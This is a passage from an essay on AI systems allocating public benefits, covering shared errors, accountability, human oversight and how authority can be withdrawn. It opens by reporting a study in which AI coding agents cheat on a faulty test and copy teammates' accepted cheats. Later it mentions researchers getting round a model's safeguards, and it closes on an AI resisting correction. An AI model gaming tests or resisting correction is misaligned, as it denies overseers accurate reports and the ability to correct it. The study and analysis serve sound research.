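AI agents' mistakes can also become more correlated after an agency has started using them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether they would copy each other's cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automatic test expected a wrong answer. They could honestly fail that test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

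When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the tests had accepted it. When that record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when it showed only honest work. Vaid varied the record to check that it was the cause. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in a newer OpenAI model.

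An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected entry still showed them a method that worked. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When nobody had yet accepted or rejected the cheat, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents who cheated from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the cheat had passed the tests, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

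Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments covered only programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but every agent followed the rules on the second.

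A housing agency might face something similar if an agent marked income documents as verified without opening them and the payment software accepted the file. Other agents that used the file as a model could learn to skip the check. Vaid cites research showing that people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so. But an agency that tested each AI agent alone could find the problem 7 percent of the time, then see it close to 94 percent of the time in use. It should test agents together if they will work together. It could also stop them from reading one another's decisions, but then they couldn't learn from good ones.

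### One fault, one repair

Defenders of automation can argue that shared errors are easier to correct. If a system makes one mistake 1,000 times, finding it once may be enough, whereas somebody has to find and correct each of the separate mistakes that 1,000 officers make. In Michigan's interim count, a single practice led to about 4,900 reversals, so changing one rule would have prevented them all. The Australian government could identify and refund hundreds of thousands of people partly because the same method had produced their debts. A government has no such way to find and notify families who lost out because an officer was tired.

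Common faults are easy to find by checking a few files. If a city audits 50 random files a month and a fault affects 5 percent of them, it has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one affected file in the first month. The auditors can then search for every other file with the same feature. Scattered errors by officers at the same rate would turn up just as often, but finding one would do little to help auditors find the rest.

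Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose the system misreads foreign pensions and wrongly refuses all ten families a year who have one. The city could audit 600 files a year and still have a better than even chance of missing all ten. Officers would probably get some of those cases right, and the difference might lead somebody to ask why. A single system would give all ten families the same answer, so the auditors would have to check unusual groups on purpose.

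Openness would help outsiders find faults that the agency has missed or doesn't want to find. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider having a body audit them. This would work well for a scheme like Robodebt, because anyone who read the averaging rule could see what was wrong with it. Publishing the instructions given to a language model would reveal less, since much of its behaviour comes from training, so experts would also need to run test cases through it.

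Fixing a language model is also less predictable than changing a line in a benefits formula. A new instruction about foreign pensions may change how the model treats other income, and an update reaches every file as quickly as the original fault did. The city can test the correction on old files first, then release it in stages.

How much all this is worth depends on how soon somebody acts. Suppose a city gets 10,000 applications a year and its officers decide 10 percent of them wrongly. Over five years, the officers make 5,000 mistakes, while an AI system that normally gets 5 percent wrong makes 2,500. But if one update during those five years causes the system to wrongly refuse another 30 percent of applicants, that adds about 58 mistakes a week until the city stops it.

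| How long the fault lasts | Mistakes by the system over five years | Mistakes by officers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2,700 | 5,000 |
| 43 weeks | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 96 weeks, as in Michigan | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| 165 weeks, as with Robodebt | 12,000 | 5,000 |

The table counts a wrongful refusal the same way whether or not the city later corrects it. If the city keeps good records, it can find the families the fault affected and send them the money. That would help a family that had borrowed to pay the rent, but it would come too late for one that had already lost its home.

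## Who answers for an AI system's allocations, and what gives it the right to decide?

How long a fault lasts depends partly on whether anyone has to answer for it. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This is close to the definition the political scientist Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An AI system may help explain a decision, but it can't suffer the consequences, so people have to bear them.

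### Explaining, judging and imposing consequences

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and had an algorithm decide instead. Calo and Citron (2021) recount in *The Automated Administrative State* that the system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Other severely disabled people spent hours alone without food or a toilet. Agency officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, and its designers and suppliers couldn't or wouldn't explain it.

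A language model can produce a reason for any decision, but it may not be the real reason. It might give a family's income as the reason when the postcode made the difference. Officers also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but the city can test an AI system by running the same file 100 times with the old postcode and 100 times with a new one. If approvals rise from 30 to 70, the postcode mattered, even if the letter to the family gave a different reason. The city can't do this with an officer, who would remember the file.

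The test works only if the city keeps the file and the exact version of the system, and lets outsiders use both. The city has to secure these rights in its contract with the supplier, who may otherwise withdraw the old version or call it a trade secret.

People outside the agency have to judge an allocation system, because a second model may share the first one's mistakes and the agency that chose the system has reasons to defend it. In Arkansas, the people who sued found errors that the agency and its partners had missed and often lacked the expertise to detect. A court then stopped the agency from using the system. But most applicants have no lawyer to do this work, and few of the people whom Michigan accused of fraud appealed.

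The operator or the supplier can bear the consequences when an AI system makes a mistake. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million a year from a city and its contract limits damages to that amount. If a fault denies 500 families the $6,700 each was due, they lose $3.35 million in total, and the supplier pays less than a third of it. Taxpayers cover the rest unless the families bear it themselves, and the officials who chose the system may lose nothing. The city could demand a higher limit, though the supplier would probably charge for it.

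If officials now face consequences that an AI system would escape, that is a serious objection to letting AI systems allocate public resources. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that officials often face no such consequences.

### Who paid for the Dutch scandal?

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. For years the tax authority treated small errors in parents' paperwork as grounds for reclaiming the full subsidy. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid her own €500 share could have to return the whole €10,000. Amnesty International says tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities. The journalist Heikkila describes a mother whose ordeal lasted nine years and whose son went to school with a hole in his shoe.

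An algorithm helped choose whom to investigate by scoring applications on how likely they were to contain errors. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that one of its factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Staff checked high-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the system didn't show them why a score was high.

Human decisions made the scandal far worse than a biased score alone would have. Officials demanded full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that practice until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that ministers, parliament, civil servants and judges had all failed the families.

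The political consequences were brief. Menno Snel, the minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election was due. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in that election, and he stayed in office until 2024.

Nobody faced criminal punishment. SCO's *Nieuwsbrief reactie SG Financiën op besluit OM* (2021), a trade-union newsletter, quotes the prosecutors' announcement that they would not investigate the tax authority or its officials. Victims challenged the decision. In July 2022 the appeal court found a reasonable suspicion that the authority had discriminated from November 2013 to 2019, when it kept a register of suspected fraud, but the authority was immune from prosecution as part of the state (Van Rij and de Vries, *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, 2022).

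Taxence reports that the immunity also covers officials whose actions count as the state's own. The court thought the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, but saw too little reason to depart from settled case law. Prosecutors would have made an exception for officials who acted for their own gain, but found no sign that any had.

Another 87 victims filed a complaint against Rutte and five other current or former members of the government. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021) explains that only the government or the lower house of parliament can order such a prosecution. The decision therefore lay with the accused politicians' colleagues and successors, and no minister stood trial.

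Dutch law can punish an official who takes a bribe much more easily than one who ruins families by following policy. An AI system gains nothing from a bribe, so its failures will mostly resemble the second official's. People fear that automation will remove the punishment for such failures, but in the Netherlands, which is only one country, there was already very little.

Parents did have named ministers to blame, however, and journalists and members of parliament could question those ministers for years. A government that puts an AI system in charge should at least name a person who must answer questions about the system and has the authority to correct its decisions.

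### When answering to voters makes decisions worse

More accountability doesn't always produce better decisions. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole model an official who knows which of two actions is better for the public. Voters have an opinion, but won't learn whether the official chose well until after the next election.

Suppose the popular action is the right one 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent of officials share the public's aims. The other 20 percent always want the wrong action. Each official makes one decision per term and can serve two terms.

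| Who decides | Chance of a good decision, first term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, directly | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| An elected official who cares most about keeping the job | 60 percent | 80 percent |
| An elected official who cares most about the decision | 80 percent | 83 percent |
| An appointed official whom voters can't remove | 80 percent | 80 percent |

An official who badly wants to stay in office always takes the popular action in her first term, even when she knows it is wrong. Good and bad officials then behave identically, so voters can't tell them apart at the election. In her second term she can't run again, so she follows her own judgment.

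If officials care more about the decision, elections help a little. An official who takes the popular action is somewhat more likely to share the public's aims, so voters re-elect her, which raises the second-term figure from 80 to 83 percent.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that the case for unaccountable officials is strongest when voters know little about the choice, learning more is difficult, and results take a long time to appear. Flood defences fit that description, and American officials have indeed spent far more on disaster relief than on preparing for disasters. Rent help fits it less well, because a city can count evictions within months.

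An AI system doesn't run for office, so it might do the appointed official's job in this model. But with these numbers, a city would do better to ask voters directly if it put the chance that the system shares the public's aims below 60 percent. And the politician who instructs the system may still be running for re-election.

The model leaves out theft and favouritism, and evidence from roads in Kenya and Java favours stronger checks against them. Auditors can look for missing gravel without rewarding anyone for popularity. A city could likewise have auditors check how an AI system spends money, while preventing politicians from influencing individual grants before an election.

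### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government presented its AI minister as an answer to theft and favouritism. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama put it in charge of overseeing public contracts and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times reported in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

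The avatar, a woman in traditional dress, addressed parliament from a screen. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* quotes its claim that, unlike humans, it had no relatives to favour or friends to give contracts to. That is attractive in a procurement official in a small country where, in Rama's words, everyone is a cousin. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the AI minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

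It is still unclear who answers for Diella's decisions. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, quotes a decree that makes Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. But ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the government never named a person with legal responsibility for Diella's decisions. Both can be true, since a prime minister may answer politically for a ministry without being liable for each contract. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

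On 16 December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors announced a case against officials at the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built and runs Diella. They suspect the agency's director and deputy director of helping to rig tenders for a criminal group. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes, and prosecutors also suspect that a businessman was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals.

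The investigation continues. By November 2026 the high court had replaced the former director's house arrest with a requirement to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The contract to develop Diella isn't among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color found no indication that anyone had used the system itself for wrongdoing.

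*How "Diella" Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026) traces a false story about the minister's arrest for taking 14 bitcoins to a Croatian satirical article. The propaganda network republished it as news, and the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated it to Vladimir Putin. The joke works because police can't arrest an avatar, which is the same gap in accountability that the opposition had pointed out.

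Diella also seems to have decided very little. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written. Rama had given different accounts of the plan. Firstpost reports that he wanted to gradually move the awarding of tenders from ministries to the AI platform, while El País quotes him as saying that the government was not delegating final decisions.

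Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026 (Kiko, *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). According to the government's summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step while humans make the decisions. In the speech itself, Rama gave Diella oversight of technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. He also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with doubts could check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

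Some of Rama's figures weaken his case for a virtual minister. He said that procedures without open competition had fallen from 31 percent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. If so, people using ordinary rules achieved most of the possible improvement on that measure before Diella evaluated any bids. But the figure doesn't measure whether the remaining competitions were honest, and the AKSHI case is about tenders that other firms did compete for.

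### Serving whoever sets the criteria

An AI system has no relatives to favour, but it can still favour someone whose friends write its instructions. Suppose two firms bid to build a clinic. Firm A bids €9 million and scores 60 out of 100 for experience. Firm B bids €10 million and scores 90. The system gives the lower bid 100 points for price and the other 90, then combines price and experience using weights that an official has set.

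| Weight on price | Weight on experience | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 92 | 90 | A |
| 70 percent | 30 percent | 88 | 90 | B |

An official who wants B to win can simply choose the weights in the second row, which costs the public another €1 million. The system calculates correctly and has no information about officials' family ties. An audit of its calculations would find nothing wrong, and either set of weights would be easy to defend in public.

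Prosecutors in the AKSHI case similarly suspect that officials favoured certain companies through unlawful criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. If the allegation is right, an incorruptible evaluator that applied the same criteria would have picked the same winners and made the result look more respectable.

Kayser-Bril fears that if outsiders can't audit the system, an insider could change its code or training data to help chosen bidders and leave no trace. Bribing a committee of human evaluators is riskier, because any member may talk.

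AI could also make rigging harder. A system that compared thousands of tenders might detect a requirement that only one firm could meet, and Rama wants Diella to supervise how officials write specifications. But someone has to decide what counts as suspicious and who receives the warning. If the warning goes only to the minister whose friend wrote the requirement, the minister may ignore it.

The remedy is to divide power, as Hume and Madison would have advised. One body could set the criteria and publish them before the bids arrive, another could run the system, and a third could record every change in a log that the other two cannot alter. Albania's prosecutors are a useful example, since they investigated AKSHI without permission from the people who ran it.

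### Does a human signature help?

Governments usually promise to keep accountability by having a person approve what the system proposes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without making them safe.

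Later evidence gives that view some support. In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2024), *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, about 1,400 people made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, and those who didn't know the advice was biased did little to correct it.

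Overseers may be no better at checking people's advice than an algorithm's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that participants didn't defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In one experiment, people followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a group stereotype. Civil servants tested soon after the childcare scandal didn't show this pattern, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. It is therefore fair to compare an officer who signs whatever a system recommends with a manager who does the same for her caseworkers.

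Human review can fail partly because officers have too little time. An officer with 200 files to approve in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each. If the system is wrong on 10 of them, and she catches three but also reverses 10 of the 190 correct decisions, the number of errors rises from 10 to 17. If she catches only three, she reduces the number of errors only if she reverses no more than two correct decisions, or about 1 percent of them, and this gets harder as the system becomes more accurate.

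She would do better with fewer files. If the system marks the 20 decisions it rates as least certain, and these contain five of the 10 errors, she has 12 minutes for each. If she catches four errors and wrongly reverses one correct decision, seven errors would remain. But she would miss errors in decisions the system rated as highly certain, so the city would still need to check some of the other files at random.

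Even careful reviewers can correct only the decisions they see. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for relying on review at the end, when designers have already settled the goals, data and trade-offs. An officer who approves Firm B's contract can confirm that 90 is more than 88, but she may not know that someone chose between weights of 70 and 80 percent.

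A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly control. Politicians may also blame the system itself, as in an observer's joke about Albania quoted by the Lowy Institute: "When unpopular decisions come, blame the bot." In both cases, the person who chose the system's goals avoids blame.

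Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the task suits one and that the agency's proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the plan. Santoro similarly wants politicians to approve a system's objectives and limits before it starts. Both proposals give more importance to an official's approval of the system's weights than to a clerk's approval of each file.

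### Better results and the right to decide

An AI system might lack the right to decide even if it has excellent results and careful overseers. Calo and Citron raise this objection about government agencies. The usual American justification for letting Congress hand power to unelected agencies is that they have the expertise and flexibility to deal with a complicated world. An agency that relies on a system it doesn't understand has given up the qualities that justified its power.

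Calo and Citron would still let agencies adopt tools that add to their expertise or flexibility. By that standard, Arkansas failed badly, while an agency that reserved cases for its own officers and tested its system against them would probably do better. The objection also applies to an agency that outsources decisions to consultants it can't supervise.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues more generally that knowing more about political questions does not give people the right to rule. He accepts that these questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others. He replies "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to anyone who concludes that those people should rule.

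A neighbour who manages money very well has no right to take over your bank account, even if you would end up richer. In Estlund's view, political power also needs a justification that all reasonable people can accept, and they can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. In Seattle, someone who puts secure homes first and someone who puts preventing evictions first would score the same AI system differently. Neither has to accept the other's test as proof that the system should be in charge.

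Jason Brennan defends nearly the opposite position in *Against Democracy* (2016). Political decisions are imposed on people by force, so he thinks everyone has a right to have competent people make them. A defendant would have a legitimate complaint against a jury that ignored the evidence, and he thinks citizens have much the same complaint against incompetent voters. If a city knowingly keeps officers who wrongly refuse twice as many families as an AI system would, those families have a complaint too.

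Brennan's argument gives the city a strong reason to use the system's advice, and perhaps to let it decide. It doesn't give the system, or the company that sells it, a right to take over without the city's permission. Estlund's argument rules out such a right, but it doesn't prevent a council from assigning the system a job. Caseworkers aren't elected either, and their authority comes from the officials above them and ultimately from voters.

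Legislatures can argue that they may authorise any tool, including one that decides alone. They already use formulas to set pensions and lotteries to choose jurors. If Seattle's council adopted and published weights for homes, rent help and repairs, and had an AI system apply them, the system would have about as much authority as a caseworker following the council's rules.

The reply is weaker when the council doesn't know what it has authorised. If it only tells a system to "spend the levy fairly", the supplier's training determines how much each consideration counts. Vague laws also leave such choices to officials, but the council can call a housing director to a public meeting and ask what she thinks fairness means. It can ask a model too, but the answer may not predict how the model will divide the money.

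A parliamentary vote can give an AI system a ministerial title without settling who answers for its decisions, as happened when parliament approved a cabinet that included Diella. The government has still not published full details of how it will oversee tenders. A law that specified the weights, the limits and the person responsible would be a much better source of authority than a title.

Some people would object even then, because they think anyone refused a home deserves to have a person consider the case. A city can largely meet that demand by giving each applicant access to an officer with enough time and authority to reverse the decision. That wouldn't satisfy people who object to a machine making the choice at all, so voters would have to decide how many extra mistakes they would accept to have a human make it.

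### What the public would accept

Many people say they would accept a large role for AI in government. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, and 51 percent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain, but 69 percent of British respondents were opposed. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people in dozens of countries about AI, reported that its respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

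These answers may reflect people's opinions of their representatives more than their opinions of AI. Chatbots may help people with tax forms, but they haven't raised anyone's taxes as representatives have, and people who dislike their parliament may welcome any alternative that a pollster mentions. Respondents also weren't choosing a particular system with known weights and a known supplier. Someone who likes the idea of an impartial algorithm might like it less after learning that the prime minister's staff configure it.

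The polls are evidence against the claim that the public would never regard an AI allocator as legitimate. But they can't authorise one, just as leading in a poll doesn't make someone mayor. Seattle's voters approved the Housing Levy in a ballot, and the city could also have them vote on whether an AI system should help divide the money. The measure could include the proposed weights and the name of the responsible official.

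## Can authority be taken back from an AI system as it can from an official?

Voters who put an AI system in charge of a housing budget would want to know how to remove it. Revocability is how quickly and completely a principal can take back authority it has delegated. It matters because one faulty update can cancel an AI system's advantage over human officials if the city is slow to stop the system.

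Stopping a fault takes several steps. Somebody has to notice the fault, have the legal power to remove the allocator, and use that power. The city then has to find a replacement and repair whatever harm it can. This process tends to stall at different steps for officials than for AI systems.

### How officials lose their jobs

Voters can remove politicians only at scheduled elections, and they seldom do. In most recent US elections, more than 90 percent of members of the House of Representatives who sought reelection won. Removal by impeachment is rarer still. Between 1789 and 2024, the House impeached 21 people and the Senate removed eight of them, all judges. These figures exclude people who resigned first, as President Nixon did.

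Permanent US federal employees are hard to dismiss because a manager has to collect evidence and give notice, and the employee can appeal. The US Government Accountability Office (2015) found in *Federal Workforce* that dismissing somebody for poor work usually took six months to a year, and sometimes longer. In 2013 agencies dismissed about 3,500 people for this reason, fewer than one in 500 employees.

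Job protection keeps some bad officers in their posts, but it also helps good ones refuse improper requests. A housing officer whom the mayor can sack at will is going to find it harder to refuse a grant to the mayor's cousin. Whether easy removal serves the public therefore depends on who has the power to remove.

US law has recently made senior officials easier to remove. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss members of many regulatory commissions only "for cause", which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission and overruled a precedent from 1935. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies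 without cause.

The court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. One of them, Lisa Cook, had already obtained an injunction that kept her in office while she challenged her removal, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The court didn't decide whether Congress may still protect lower officials from removal. The ruling could eventually affect ordinary civil servants too, because their protection rests largely on older decisions that it may have called into question.

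### Nineteen days in June

An AI system may be easier to remove than an official because it has no term of office or pension, and nobody owes it a hearing. Its misconduct may also be easier to detect. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay on using AI to improve how organisations are run, notes that few human leaders would consent to round-the-clock monitoring, while developers could design AI systems to be monitored this way from the start. A city could record every document that a system opened before it refused a family's application. But records help only if somebody acts on them, and the officials behind Robodebt ignored repeated warnings.

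Once somebody acts, an AI system can be removed very quickly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the company received a government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

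Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the Commerce Department had given Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. A government could not dismiss all of an agency's caseworkers that quickly.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same ones. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more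 than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Most users probably lost little. The consultancy Gartner thought the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Some people did lose work in progress. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes the British MP Alistair Carns as saying that researchers in Britain had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost Mythos 5 that month. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, connects that loss with a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

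The June withdrawal is good evidence that a government can switch off a new model, but not that it can switch off one that has been deciding rent help for three years.

It also raises the question of who can switch the system off. A British hospital had no say in the order, and a city in Washington State would have had none. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Export control law may not fit what the government did, according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the message to other countries was not to build their future on American AI.

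The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model, and letting emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless new evidence supports renewing them. Officials have long had similar protections. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that by October the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing new models. A city that buys an AI allocator under these conditions can remove it at any time, but the federal government can also suspend the model it depends on.

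### Removing a system that people rely on

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon better shows what happens once a system is in regular use. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology* reports that he gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

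Some agencies could stop using Claude quickly. The Department of Health and Human Services had given it to all staff only in December, and told them at once that it would disable the service, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Pentagon, which had used Claude on its classified networks and in Maven, its main platform for organising intelligence, missed its late-August deadline. On 11 September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, still described the move as unfinished. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprinted BBC report, staff used Claude until about a week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped.

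Neither the law nor the software itself held up the Pentagon's phase-out of Claude. Anthropic sued, but the phase-out went ahead, and in September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes.

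What people had built around the model took the longest to replace. The chief executive of a government contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Engineers had used Claude to write prompts and workflows for Maven, and the contractor Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The government also needed help from Anthropic, the supplier it was dismissing, and Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it didn't cooperate.

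Competition makes withdrawal even harder, because governments rarely give up a useful tool while their enemies keep theirs. The United States attacked Iran the day after the order, and its forces kept using Claude in that war. A housing office has no enemies, but a mayor might still hesitate to go back to ten-week waits if the next city answers in a day.

A housing office would have more trouble with lost staff. Suppose a city gets 10,000 applications a year and an officer can decide 500. The city used to employ 20 officers, and an AI system now does most of the work. If the city has to withdraw the system and needs six months to hire and train people, the backlog depends on how many officers it kept:

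| Officers kept | Applications decided in six months | Applications still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | None |
| 10 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 1 | 250 | 4,750 |

Twenty officers would only keep up with new applications, so going back to that number wouldn't clear the backlog. A city that had kept one officer would need nearly two years to clear it with 25 officers.

A fault that wrongly refuses another 30 percent of applicants would hurt 1,500 families in those six months, but switching the system off would leave 4,750 families without an answer. So the city might reasonably keep running a system it knows is faulty, even though it has the legal right to remove it.

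Reserving 500 random cases a year to test the system would give only one officer enough work to stay practised at deciding them. The city could add a cheaper fallback, such as a second supplier's model or a simple points score that clerks can apply. It would have to rehearse the switch, because officers who have never used the points score will be slow with it when they need it.

Some governments are cutting staff before they have tested any fallback. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that the General Services Administration, which runs US federal buildings and purchasing, planned to automate a million hours of work a year after losing nearly 40 percent of its staff. That is roughly the work of 500 full-time employees, whom the agency would have to hire if the automation failed.

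A city could protect itself from its supplier by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) the developer has published, on its own computers. Nobody could then switch the system off from outside. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If the developer discovered a dangerous fault, it could warn the city but couldn't withdraw the model.

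### If the state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower way for people to lose the power to take authority back. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes and too few soldiers. This dependence helps keep the visible controls on government, elections and courts, effective.

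If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil money and need little from their taxpayers. They argue that this could happen without a hostile AI system or a coup, as each agency replaces its staff with a system that is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes.

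Comparing AI systems with officials one office at a time does not measure the leverage that citizens lose as the replacements add up. A system could be judged better than the officials in the housing office, then in the tax office, then in the police, and each comparison would be correct but would leave out this cumulative loss.

People disagree about whether staff keep leaders honest. In the discussion under *A Case for Superhuman Governance*, a reader worried that democracy may depend on policymakers needing thousands of bureaucrats. The essay's author doubted this, because small organisations often behave better than large ones and hiring more managers isn't known to improve a chief executive's motives. The reader answered that successful startups begin with unusually good leaders and decline towards the average as they grow. Governments don't go through that selection, the reader argued,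 so they rely on built-in checks.

Pensioners are a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They do little paid work and few could fight, yet pensions take about half of what Spain and Germany spend on the five areas compared earlier. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners' votes count only because millions of working people would resist a government that cancelled an election. Nobody can yet tell which explanation is right, because every existing democracy still needs most of its citizens.

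Others expect loyal AI advisers to warn people in time and help them organise. Kulveit's later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), objects that people tend to answer a worry about one institution by relying on another with the same problem. For example, they trust the state to keep the economy serving people, without asking what will keep the state serving people once it no longer needs their taxes.

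One city's rent assistance system hardly changes how much the state needs its people. The argument applies much more to armies, police forces and tax offices, and to the number of agencies that automate before anyone checks whether citizens can still stop them.

### Why accepting correction is a separate requirement

Nearly the right preferences don't guarantee that an AI system will step aside when the public asks, and they can even give it a reason to resist.

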